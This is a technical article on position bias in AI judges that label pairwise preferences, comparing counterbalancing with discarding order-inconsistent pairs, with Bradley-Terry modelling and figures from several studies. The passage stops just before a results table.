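# Counterbalancing Versus Discarding Order-Inconsistent Pairs in AI Preference Labels

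## How an AI judge labels a pair, and how order changes the verdict

An AI judge is a language model asked to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use AI judges because human comparisons are slow and expensive. The verdicts become pairwise labels, records of which response won, which are used to train new models and rank them on leaderboards. However, the judge often picks a different winner when the two responses are swapped in its prompt and nothing else changes.

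Developers have two main remedies for order effects. With counterbalancing, they show each response first as often as second, or make both positions equally likely, and keep every pair. With a consistency filter, they judge each pair in both orders, keep the pairs with the same winner and discard the rest. The share of pairs kept is the retention rate. The two methods can produce quite different datasets from the same verdicts, and which one is better depends on what a change of winner indicates about a pair.

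### From prompt to label

A pair consists of two responses, X and Y, to the same user question, either from two models or from one model run twice. A script pastes the question and both responses into a judging template, with X in slot A and Y in slot B. In a very short template from *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), the model is cast as an impartial judge and must compare the responses on quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness, then give exactly one label: A, B or tie. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, part of the documentation for pairwiseLLM, an R package for comparing writing samples, includes a more elaborate template. Its instructions are to build a case for each sample before deciding and not to default to the first one read, and it allows no ties.

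The wording of the prompt can change the verdict. Yagubyan gave ten questions to two judges, using two templates that asked for the same thing in different words, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases.

Next, a parser looks for the verdict in the judge's output, and data is lost when it can't find one. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for free-text answers, and about 24% of the outputs failed to parse because they hit the length cap before giving a verdict. Ayyagari attributes the failures to repetition loops, which an unusually small reasoning budget made more likely. Requiring a fixed output structure with a separate verdict field nearly eliminated the failures.

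The script then has to translate the chosen slot back into a response, since "A" means X only when X was in slot A. It usually records 1 if X won, 0 if Y won, and 0.5 for a tie. Some developers instead store a soft label, a probability such as 0.7 in favour of X. Neither kind of label shows which response came first, so the order is lost unless someone saves it separately.

A developer can use these labels to fit a reward model, which learns from many pairs to score a single response, and then train a language model to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-8B on human labels about where an advertisement should sit in a chatbot's answer. For advertisements without a sponsorship notice,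 the model's accuracy at predicting human labels it had not seen rose from 36.5% to 55.8%. DPO takes an AI judge's labels in the same form, including the wrong ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions another use, after training, in which a system writes several responses to a user and a judge picks the one the user sees.

Labels are also used to rank finished systems. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, a judge compares each candidate model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The average of the 1s, 0s and 0.5s is the candidate's win rate, which determines its place on the leaderboard. In Ayyagari's runs the baseline's answer always came first and the candidate's second, so any preference the judge had for one position directly affected every candidate's win rate.

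### Why one verdict is not enough

Such a lean is called position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the response in the first slot, or the one in the second, regardless of content. Rerun noise, by contrast, is the change in a verdict when someone resubmits the identical prompt, with the responses in the same order.

Suppose the judge answers "A" for the pair above. It may favour X on content, it may favour slot A, or the verdict may have been close to a toss-up that would come out differently on the next call. A single verdict isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Repeating the identical prompt exposes toss-ups but not position bias, because X is still in slot A and a judge that always picked slot A would give the same answer each time. Reversing the order once doesn't settle the question either, because the reversed prompt is also a new call and a different winner could be noise.

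Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both consistency across repeated runs and the effect of order. They tested 17 judges with three to five runs per item and both orders, at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human labels, Qwen 3 8B's individual runs matched its own majority verdict 99.5% of the time, but its verdict changed on 18.9% of items when the order changed. MiniMax M2.7's verdict changed with order almost as often, on 18.1% of items, but its runs matched their majority only 94.3% of the time. So order accounts for nearly all of Qwen's changes, while a good part of MiniMax's may be noise, a difference that the rate of changed verdicts alone doesn't show.

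To measure rerun noise by itself, Ayyagari held the order fixed and ran four judges ten times on each item, again at temperature zero. The share of run pairs that disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Disagreement was concentrated on some items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs disagreed 4.9% of the time on Arena-Hard overall, but around 40% of the time on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud providers batch and route requests, though the experiments do not establish this. *Rating Roulette*, by Haldar and Hockenmaier, found that judges' numerical scores also had low reliability across repeated runs.

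Yagubyan got a higher figure. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the responses for 29 tasks 50 times, at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of trials departed from the majority verdict. These departures were concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 8 of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each judge. Yagubyan presents these as repeated identical evaluations, but the protocol randomised the order of the responses across trials. If the order did vary, the 13.6% combines rerun noise with the effect of order, and it is safer to read it as total instability. At temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

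The same experiment shows how easily position can be confounded with content. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, "A" won the majority on 21 of 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a first-position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the responses labelled A, and Yagubyan concedes that a preference for its own text could explain part of the result.

These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Yagubyan counts trials that differ from the majority and Ayyagari counts pairs of runs that disagree. If one of ten runs on an item gives a different verdict from the other nine, the item scores 10% on Yagubyan's measure and 20% on Ayyagari's (9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs).

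### The two-order test

The standard check is to judge every pair twice, once in each order, and compare the winners. With ties allowed, the results fall out like this:

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X wins | X wins | Consistent pair, winner X |
| Y wins | Y wins | Consistent pair, winner Y |
| X wins | Y wins | Flipped pair: the first position wins twice |
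| Y wins | X wins | Flipped pair: the second position wins twice |
| Tie | Tie | Stable tie, no winner |
| Tie in one order | A win in the other | Partial change |

In a partial change, the judge's verdict changes but the win does not pass from one response to the other. Feng et al. and Ai et al. both count these cases as inconsistent, so their published rates are somewhat higher than the share of pairs whose winner flipped. Stable ties are a problem for standard DPO, which needs a preferred and a rejected response, though a leaderboard can count one as half a win for each side.

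A single flipped pair does not establish position bias, but many flipped pairs can if one position wins more of them than the other. Suppose a judge has rerun noise but no position bias, so it picks X with probability p in either order. The first position wins twice if the judge picks X when X is first (probability p) and Y when Y is first (probability 1 − p), which has probability p(1 − p). The second position wins twice if the judge picks Y when X is first and X when Y is first, which has probability (1 − p)p. These probabilities are equal for any p, so noise alone splits the flips evenly between the positions, and an uneven split is evidence of position bias.

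The paired test counts the pairs whose verdict flips and how many of those went to the first position, then calculates how often the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. If 40 pairs flip and split 28 to 12, that probability is about 1.7%. Consistent pairs drop out of the calculation because each one contributes one win for the first position and one for the second.

Leaving out the consistent pairs can make a judge's position bias look much larger. pairwiseLLM's documentation includes archived results for 190 pairs, drawn from 20 writing samples and judged in both orders with no ties allowed. With the template described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were each consistent on 83.7% of pairs and flipped on the other 31. Across all verdicts, DeepSeek-R1 chose the first position 57.6% of the time and GPT-4o 41.8%. The published shares imply that, on the flipped pairs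 alone, DeepSeek-R1 chose the first position both times on about 30 of 31, and GPT-4o chose the second both times on all 31. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, flipped on 20 pairs, which split roughly 11 to 9 between the two positions.

The same 20 samples recur throughout those pairs, so the flips are not independent and a formal test would overstate the certainty. Even so, a 30-to-1 split is hard to attribute to chance. An even split doesn't rule out bias, because a judge might favour the first position on one kind of pair and the second on another, and the two biases would cancel in the count. The package's documentation warns against treating a non-significant result as proof that bias is absent.

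### A model with an order term

The paired test gives the direction of position bias. To weigh the bias against the judge's preference between the responses, it helps to have a model. The usual starting point is one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model each response has a strength score, and the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two scores. Write Δ for that difference, the preference gap. Then

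P(X wins) = σ(Δ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 means even odds. A gap of 1 means odds of e (about 2.7) to one in favour of X.

The order effect, b, is the log-odds that a response gains from being in the favoured position. X wins with probability σ(Δ + b) when it is in that position and σ(Δ − b) when Y is.

For a pair with Δ = 1 and b = 1, the judge would choose X with probability σ(1), about 0.73, if order had no effect. The probability rises to σ(2), about 0.88, when X is in the favoured position. It falls to σ(0) = 0.50 when X is in the other position, so the judge is equally likely to choose either item despite its clear preference for X.

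The same numbers determine rerun noise. Two runs of the prompt with X in the favoured position give different verdicts about 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12), and two runs with X in the other position do so half the time. In this model, rerun noise depends on the order, so it isn't a fixed property of the judge or even of the pair.

The model also gives a way to measure b. If the two calls in the worked pair are independent, the favoured position wins twice with probability 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44, and the other position wins twice with probability 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.06. The ratio is about 7.4, which is e². In general, the odds of X winning are e^(Δ + b) in one order and e^(Δ − b) in the other. Dividing the first by the second cancels the preference gap Δ and leaves e^(2b). So if every pair has the same order effect, the ratio of the two flip counts estimates e^(2b) for the whole dataset, however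 much the pairs differ in quality. DeepSeek-R1's split of 30 to 1 gives a b of about 1.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's split of 11 to 9 gives about 0.1. The DeepSeek figure could be well off because it depends on a single flip in the minority direction.

Ai and colleagues fit a version of the formula above with one more parameter, for how readily a judge declares a tie. When that parameter is zero, the two formulas are the same.

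Using a single b for every pair is a simplification, and b may have to be large to describe a judge like Qwen 3 8B. A judge that reverses its verdict when the order is swapped, but almost never on a rerun in the same order, needs large log-odds with opposite signs in the two orders. For example, with Δ = 1 and b = 6, X wins 99.9% of the time in one order and 0.7% in the other.

### How often verdicts change

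Feng and colleagues sampled 1,120 answer pairs while building SAGE, a test suite that scores judges on their consistency without human labels. They ran each pair in both orders and counted it as inconsistent unless the judge picked the same answer, or called a tie, both times. Llama 3 8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Random variation between runs can't by itself explain the Llama figure, because it would make a judge with no position bias inconsistent at most two thirds of the time. A judge would reach that maximum by choosing either answer or a tie with equal probability.

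These models are small, but larger ones also change their verdicts with order. Ai and colleagues tested eight frontier judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of responses that differed essentially only in where the same advertisement appeared. The swap error, which is the share of comparisons in which swapping the responses' positions changed which one the judge preferred, averaged 31.4% across the eight judges. The lowest for any judge was 24.4%.

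Norman and colleagues found much lower rates. Their 17 judges averaged 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, whose 350 items carry labels for objective correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on 3.8% of MT-Bench items and 2.2% of JudgeBench items. Its rate in the advertising study was at least 24.4%, more than six times its rate on either benchmark. Some of that gap comes from differences in the studies' prompts and questions, but near-identical responses also give a judge little basis for choosing other than position. Because the rates depend on the judge and on how similar the paired responses are, a rate from one dataset is a poor guide to how many pairs a filter would discard from another.

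## The case for counterbalancing and keeping every pair

The case for keeping every pair is that the developer's script controls which response the judge sees first, so the developer can cancel the order effect without measuring it. If each response appears first half the time, any advantage of the first slot goes to both equally. On this view, a pair whose label flips with the order is usually one where the preference gap is smaller than the order effect, and discarding it loses a real comparison because of an effect that a balanced design would have cancelled.

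A consistency filter can discard pairs on which the judge has a clear preference. For the pair from the last section with Δ = 1 and b = 1, the judge clearly prefers X, but its choice changes between the two orders in half of all two-order tests, and the filter then discards the pair.

### One call per pair, in random order

Counterbalancing can take only one judge call per pair. The script either randomizes which system's response goes first or alternates the order so that each system goes first equally often. A consistency filter needs a second call with the order reversed to detect a flip.

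An early experiment shows how much order can matter. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT compared its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, an open model. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. A developer who used only one order would have concluded that Vicuna was either far worse or far better than ChatGPT, depending on the order. With random order, Vicuna's expected win rate is 42.5%, midway between the two.

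Random order removes this overall tilt, but many individual labels are still errors that go against the judge's own preference. Suppose Δ = 1 again, with a stronger order effect of b = 2. The judge picks X 95% of the time when X is in the favoured position and 27% of the time when it isn't, so under random order X gets the label 61% of the time. The other 39% of labels are errors, compared with 27% if order had no effect, and most of them occur when X is in the unfavoured position. With Δ = 1 and b = 6, the values that described a judge like Qwen 3 8B, X gets the label 50.3% of the time, and the order almost entirely determines which response wins.

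Randomising the order therefore turns a systematic error into noise, which stops one system from gaining an advantage over another because of its position. The noise still pulls every win rate towards 50%, so randomising doesn't restore the rate the judge would have produced without an order effect. It also doesn't help much with a training set that has one label per pair, unless the training method tolerates a good deal of label noise.

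### Two calls per pair, and how to combine them

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost, and the same money would buy single verdicts on twice as many pairs. Which option is better for estimating a win rate depends on where the variation comes from. If every pair had Δ = 1 and b = 2, the average of two random-order verdicts on separate pairs would have a variance of 0.119. The average of two verdicts on one pair, one in each order, would have a variance of 0.060, because X would get the favoured slot exactly once. With b = 0, the two designs are equally good. When Δ varies a lot between pairs, new pairs become more valuable, because a second verdict on one pair gives no information about the others. For training labels, the second verdict serves a different purpose, which is to remove the order effect from each label.

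With two verdicts in hand, the developer has to combine them. If the judge's probabilities are available, one option is to average those. For the pair with Δ = 1 and b = 1, the average of 0.88 and 0.50 is 0.69. Another option is to average the log-odds, which are 2 and 0. Their average is 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, exactly the probability with no order effect. The gap between the two methods widens as the order effect grows:

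| Order effect b | P(X wins), favoured position | P(X wins), other position | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove that this pattern is general. Averaging log-odds recovers Δ exactly, because the +b and −b cancel. Averaging probabilities shrinks the result towards one half whenever neither Δ nor b is zero. The distance from one half gets multiplied by

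(1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²), where u = tanh(Δ/2) and t = tanh(b/2).

For the pairs in the table, the factor is 0.82 at b = 1 and 0.48 at b = 2. It is always positive, so the average of the probabilities always gives the same winner as Δ.

A developer who only needs a winner can therefore use either average. The choice matters for soft labels, where 0.61 and 0.73 are different training targets, and to some extent for rankings. Suppose X is one unit stronger than Y, Y is one unit stronger than Z, and b = 2. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of X beating Z must equal the log-odds of X beating Y plus the log-odds of Y beating Z. Averaging probabilities gives log-odds of 0.45 for each one-unit gap and 1.05 for the two-unit gap. The two smaller gaps add up to only 0.90, so no set of strength scores fits all three comparisons. Cai and colleagues add that the misfit can be small in practice, because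 averaging often behaves much like a uniform rescaling of the scores.

A weakness of averaging log-odds is that small changes in probabilities close to 0 or 1 can greatly change the estimate. With Δ = 1 and b = 6, the judge picks X with probability 0.9991 in the favourable order. If the recorded value were 0.9999 instead, the estimate of Δ would rise from 1 to 2.1, although the judge's behaviour would look the same.

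Both averages also need probabilities, and often the developer has only a winner from each order. A flipped pair then averages to 0.5, the same score as a tie. The developer can instead sample each order several times and use the frequencies, or fit an order term over the whole dataset. The fit is a logistic regression with one row per verdict. Each row contains the two items and which came first, and the regression estimates a strength score for every item and one value of b for the judge.

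In such a fit, even a bare flip is informative, so a developer who filters out flipped pairs loses evidence. The judge picks the favoured position both times with probability σ(b + Δ) × σ(b − Δ), which is the same for Δ and −Δ and highest at Δ = 0. A flip therefore doesn't show which response the judge prefers, but it is evidence that the gap between them, Δ, is small relative to the order effect, b.

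The regression assumes that the order effect b is the same for every pair. Averaging the two log-odds within a pair doesn't require this assumption. Any two log-odds can be written as Δ + b and Δ − b, so b cancels in the average even if it differs from pair to pair.

### From averaged scores to soft labels

Developers averaged over both orders well before anyone worked out these properties. Wang and colleagues called their version balanced position calibration. The judge writes an explanation and then scores both responses from 1 to 10. It does this several times in each order, and the response with the higher average score wins. If appearing first adds the same number of points to either response, the bonus doesn't affect which one wins.

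Their experiment compares the two kinds of counterbalancing, using six samples per question for each. One arm put the responses in random order for each sample, and the other used three samples in each order. GPT-4 matched the majority label of three human annotators on 60.9% of questions with random order and 62.5% with both orders. ChatGPT matched it on 55.6% and 58.7%. Both differences favour using both orders within a pair, but the evidence is weak because each difference amounts to between one and three of the 80 questions.

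Wang and colleagues also sent the 20% of questions with the most mixed verdicts to human annotators, which raised GPT-4's agreement with the key from 62.5% to 73.8%. The human labels appear to be the same ones used in the key. If so, those 16 questions were certain to match it, and the gain implies that the averaged verdict had been wrong on about 9 of them. This is evidence against treating such pairs like all the others.

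*HRLAIF* (2024) describes the same kind of averaging for training data, where the response with the higher average score becomes the preferred one. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had already kept the strength of the preference as well. Their judge first reasons about the two responses, and the script then records the probabilities that the judge's next token is "1" or "2". The script repeats this with the order reversed and averages the two distributions into a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4. They trained a reward model on these labels with cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the label. They used every pair in training, and a pair on which the two orders disagree usually has a label close to one half.

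Human evaluators preferred the resulting summarisation model to its starting point 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. When they compared the two trained models directly, they were evenly split. Averaged AI labels therefore matched human labels on that task, but this result doesn't show whether averaging beats discarding. Because Lee and colleagues averaged probabilities, their labels also have the shrinkage described above.

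Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, come closer to measuring how useful order-inconsistent pairs are. They had Llama-3.1-8B judge pairs in both orders, with ties allowed, and compared two ways of combining the results. The first method took the most probable verdict in each order and combined the two verdicts. The second averaged the two probability distributions before picking a verdict. On RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs with a known better response, accuracy rose from 56.7% with the first method to 73.1% with the second. On MT-Bench it rose from 57.5% to 78.1%.

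The two methods can differ only on pairs where the judge's verdict changes with the order, so the whole gain comes from those pairs. A tie earned half a point. If the first method called all the inconsistent pairs ties, the second must have averaged at least 0.66 points on them, and more if some pairs were consistent. The judge still had a usable preference on many of the inconsistent pairs, which could be recovered from the probabilities but not from the verdicts alone.

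This is probably the best result in favor of keeping every pair, but it comes from a small judge. With GPT-4o, in a version of the test without ties, averaging first raised RewardBench accuracy by only 0.2 points when the judge reasoned before answering and 0.8 points when it didn't. After reasoning, GPT-4o's probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that they carried almost no differences in strength to average. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning generally narrows the spread of a judge's probabilities, and that it makes severe position bias more common.

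The results also suggest that a developer should store the averaged probability, not just the winner. For Llama, picking a winner from the averaged distribution improved accuracy but increased the mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. Using the mean of that distribution as the prediction gave about the same accuracy, 73.2%, with an error of 0.222. For example, suppose a pair's averaged probability is 0.61 and X is better 61% of the time. Storing X as the winner has an expected squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.25 for storing a tie and 0.24 for storing 0.61.

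### Estimating the order effect itself

Two papers from 2026 treat the order effect as a quantity to estimate. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, combine labels from humans and AI judges, and allow ties. Write L₁ for the log-odds of X beating Y when X comes first, and L₂ for the same log-odds when Y comes first. Let b be positive if the judge favours the first position and negative if it favours the second. Then

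L₁ = Δ + b and L₂ = Δ − b, so Δ = (L₁ + L₂)/2 and b = (L₁ − L₂)/2.

With one order, the developer has one equation for two unknowns, however many calls they make. Ties don't interfere, because the probability of a tie cancels when the developer compares X's wins with Y's. In simulations where the true bias was known, Zhang and colleagues found that their estimate converged to it with both orders but not with one.

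The result assumes that position is the judge's only bias. It also applies to probabilities, but the judges in the experiments returned only labels, so b has to be estimated from many pairs. The experiments on real data ran three judges at temperature zero on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The table gives the number of flipped pairs on which each position won twice. It also compares two estimates of the order effect, one calculated from the ratio of those counts with the formula from the last section and the other from the full model.

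| Judge | First position won twice | Second position won twice | b from the flip counts | b from Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −3.3 | −4.7 |

The two estimates agree well for the first two judges. They differ for Claude Haiku 4.5, which isn't surprising when one side of the ratio is a single pair, but either value means that position nearly always outweighs content. DeepSeek-V4-Flash seems to lean slightly towards the second position, because fair coin tosses would rarely give a split as uneven as 68 to 38 (about 0.5% of the time, if the flips are independent). Zhang and colleagues instead call it effectively free of position bias, because its range of plausible values includes zero.

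The Haiku row is the clearest example of how much data filtering can discard, since it would remove 795 pairs. But with only verdicts, without probabilities, those pairs all average to 0.5, so a developer who keeps them learns mainly that the order effect is large.

Developers also need to estimate a judge's order effect, b, on the data at hand rather than reuse an earlier estimate, because b depends on the task and the prompt as well as on the judge. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fitted a position term for Claude Haiku 4.5 on answers to factual questions and got +0.05, practically zero. For GPT-4o-mini they got −0.84, fairly close to the SummEval value.

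Cai and colleagues ask whether every pair has to appear in both orders. They use the same statistical model with an order term, b, and write Δ as the difference between two items' strength scores, s. Suppose three models play a round robin, with X shown before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The log-odds for the first-shown model are s_X − s_Y + b, s_Y − s_Z + b and s_Z − s_X + b. Their sum is 3b because the strengths cancel. Three pairs, each judged in only one order, are therefore enough to separate the order effect from the models' strengths.

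To estimate the bonus for the first position, b, separately from the items' strengths, the comparisons must link all the items. They must also contain at least one loop around which the order terms don't cancel. The shortest such loop is a pair judged in both orders, where the order terms add up to 2b. In the fixed layout of Ayyagari's Arena-Hard runs, every candidate is compared only with the baseline, which always comes first. This layout has no loops, so a bonus for the first position can't be distinguished from a stronger baseline.

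This shortcut suits leaderboards, where each model appears in many comparisons. It rarely helps with training data, where the two responses in a pair typically appear nowhere else, so the only available loop is the pair itself in both orders. Random order can still show that a judge leans towards one slot overall, but recovering Δ for a particular pair requires the second call or a further assumption about how the gaps vary.

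To test their method, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks, with every comparison judged in both orders. They then deliberately unbalanced the data for five order-sensitive judges, so that only 5% of comparisons had the swapped order. A fit that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting held-out human preferences, while the fit with an order term stayed stable. No careful developer would create such an extreme imbalance, so the result is best read as evidence that an order term can compensate for badly designed data. Developers with balanced data have less to gain from adding one.

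### The objection from other biases

The main objection to counterbalancing is that it addresses only position bias and leaves a judge's other biases in place. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, one worded more elaborately than the other, and it chose the more elaborate answer every time. Swapping the order can't fix this, because the wording is the same in either position.

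They also measured the damage, using test sets of 30 answers to a factual question. Exactly five answers in each set were fully correct, and wordiness was assigned independently of correctness. The task was to recover those five from a judge's pairwise verdicts. Counting wins recovered 61% of them, and so did a majority vote over both orders.

Xu and colleagues prove that a judge's bias toward wordy answers can't be corrected by adding a term for wordiness to the regression, like the one for order. Let θ be an answer's true quality, let x be 1 if the answer is wordy and 0 if it is terse, and let c be the judge's bonus for wordiness. The judge responds to θ + cx. Adding any number δ to the quality of every wordy answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every θ + cx unchanged, so the probability of every verdict also stays the same.

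For example, if a wordy answer beats a terse one with log-odds of 1, it may be better by 1 with no wordiness bonus, equally good with a bonus of 1, or worse by 1 with a bonus of 2. In all 48 sets of real verdicts tested, changing c made no difference to how well the model fitted. This was true even of the largest sets, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. Any estimate of c came entirely from the analyst's assumptions.

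Order effects don't have this problem because the order can be swapped between two calls without changing the quality of either answer. The order effect then shows up as a difference between the two calls. Swapping doesn't isolate the effect of wordiness, because each answer is equally wordy in both calls.

Defenders of counterbalancing can reply that the objection applies equally to the consistency filter. If a judge prefers the wordier response in both orders, the pair is consistent and the filter keeps it, so the objection is no reason to discard flipped pairs.

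Counterbalancing can also correct for wordiness bias, as it does for position bias. Xu and colleagues wrote a terse and a wordy version of each answer and gave both the same quality score in their model. Wordiness then varies while quality stays fixed, so the verdicts determine c. This is much harder than swapping two slots because someone has to rewrite the responses without changing their substance. For most training data, the developer also wants a verdict on the original response, not a rewritten one.

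In both replies, balancing the order recovers only the judge's own preference, which may still differ from a human's. Subtracting the effect of length isn't safe either, since longer answers are sometimes better. On SummEval, where length correlates with human ratings, Xu and colleagues found that correcting for length lowered recovery of the best summaries from 52% to 43%. On a set of pairs designed so that the worse answer looks more attractive, their correction for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%, but they had fitted it using human labels. Cai and colleagues also treat order effects separately from differences with human preferences. Their method first removes the order effect using the AI verdicts alone, then needs a limited number of human comparisons to bring the resulting scores closer to human preferences.

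## The case for discarding pairs whose winner changes

When the judge picks X in one order and Y in the other, the responses are the same in both calls, so neither verdict is good evidence about which is better. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of language models' research ideas, treats such a reversal as a sign that the judge can't resolve the comparison. Its Bradley–Terry ranking uses only pairs with the same winner in both orders, and the paper publishes the remaining pairs in a separate list. The paper objects to averaging because it would erase this information. A stable tie and a flipped pair get the same average, although the judge repeated its verdict only for the tie.

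A developer can avoid that loss by saving both raw verdicts alongside the average. The argument for discarding is stronger for training data, because DPO and similar methods need a winner, and a flipped pair doesn't have one. Choosing the winner by coin toss gives the wrong label half the time when one response is better. If 20% of pairs flip, the coin tosses alone could make a tenth of all labels wrong.

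Storing both verdicts as contradictory labels also biases training. For one label, the DPO loss is −log σ(m), where m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. With both labels, the loss is −log σ(m) − log σ(−m), which is lowest at m = 0. The pair therefore penalises any change in the model's original preference between the two responses, even if that preference was wrong.

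Filtering can also give much more accurate labels. For the earlier pair with Δ = 1 and b = 2, a single verdict in random order goes against the judge's preference 39% of the time. When both orders agree on a winner, the label does so only 12% of the time. However, the two orders agree in just 29% of tests of such a pair, so filtering discards the other 71%.

### Strict and lenient rules

The strict rule keeps a winner only if the judge picks the same response in both orders. The lenient rule also keeps a winner if the judge picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. Both rules discard pairs with opposite winners. Developers also have to decide what to do with pairs that tie in both orders.

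*PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of filtering. The team trained a small judge model on verdicts from GPT-3.5, after removing every sample whose verdict conflicted when they swapped the responses, which left 300,000 samples. When they later compared finished models to rank them, they also ran each comparison in both orders, but they recorded conflicting verdicts as ties instead of dropping them. This difference is reasonable, since a ranking can make use of ties.

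### A filtered music dataset

In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts audio, to produce labels for training a reward model for generated music. Qwen3-Omni compared 129,545 pairs of clips in both orders, on musicality and on how well each clip followed its prompt. The researchers kept a label only if the two verdicts matched, counting a tie in both orders as a match. They published enough figures to show what this filter removed.

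The filter kept 114,694 musicality labels (88.5%) and 117,828 prompt-following labels (91.0%). The final dataset, CMI-Pref-Pseudo, contains the roughly 110,000 pairs that passed on both. The musicality verdicts were distributed as follows, where A and B are the two clips and not the positions:

| Verdicts | Clip A wins | Clip B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 51.96% | 40.96% | 7.08% |
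| B shown first | 59.27% | 33.48% | 7.25% |
| Kept labels | 57.80% | 36.97% | 5.22% |

Each clip's win rate was about 7 points higher when it came second, so Qwen3-Omni favours the second position. Subtracting the kept labels from the totals shows that the filter discarded flipped pairs, which were about 6.4% of all pairs, and partial changes, which were another 5.1%. The first position won in both orders on at most 0.75% of all pairs, so the second position won in both orders on at least 88% of the flipped pairs. The ratio formula from the first section then gives an order effect of about 1 or more in favour of the second position.

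Some pairs may still have been discarded because of random variation between runs, since two runs of Qwen3-Omni disagreed on about 6% of 500 pairs from a separate test set. But the flips were too lopsided for random variation alone to explain them.

Ma and colleagues say that the filter corrects the position bias visible in the first two rows. They also note that they didn't shuffle the pairs, so clip A may have been better on average, and an uneven split among the kept labels doesn't indicate a fault. But without shuffling, the correct share of wins for A is unknown, so the split can't show whether the kept set is representative either. Even a set with the right share could be missing most of the close comparisons, a possibility the next section examines.

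The training runs partly support the idea that a smaller set is enough. Ma and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of filtered data and then fine-tuned them on human labels. With 64,000 filtered pairs, accuracy on human-labelled test pairs was 77.8% for musicality and 74.0% for prompt-following. With all 110,000 pairs, it was 76.1% and 73.5%. At that scale, filtering out 15% of the original pairs probably does little harm to accuracy. Accuracy was clearly worse with the smallest set of 4,000 pairs, at 72.6% and 66.4%, so a developer with few pairs may not get the same result.

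Labels that passed the filter still couldn't safely be treated as certain. Ma and colleagues dropped the stable ties for training, then softened the remaining labels so that the winner got a target of 0.9 instead of 1. Accuracy after fine-tuning was higher with softening than without it (77.8% versus 75.2%, and 74.0% versus 71.0%). They attribute the lower accuracy without softening to differences between the AI-labelled and human-labelled data, which they say made the model confidently wrong. None of these runs compares filtered with unfiltered labels, so they don't show that the filter helped.

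### Do the discarded labels deserve to go?

The best check is to compare kept and discarded labels with human preferences. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) provides figures for this comparison. Its benchmark, EditJudgeBias, tests AI judges of edited images on 1,196 samples, each with a source image, an editing instruction and the result. For pairwise judging, the benchmark has 616 pairs of edits made for the same request, 438 of which have a clear human preference. Four of the five judges were general models, and the fifth was VIEScore, a scoring rubric for image editing, run on GPT-4o.

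They first separated the effect of order from rerun noise. Swapping the order reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5's verdicts, the highest rate among the five judges, while resubmitting the identical prompt reversed 10.5%. Rerun reversal rates across the five judges ranged from 1.0% to 10.5%. A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, run separately as a replication, reversed 45.5% of verdicts on a swap and 1.2% on a rerun. For Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B, order therefore accounts for most of the pairs a filter discards.

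Huang and colleagues then applied the strict and lenient rules. In the table, coverage is the share of pairs that get a winner, and accuracy is how often that winner matches the human preference.

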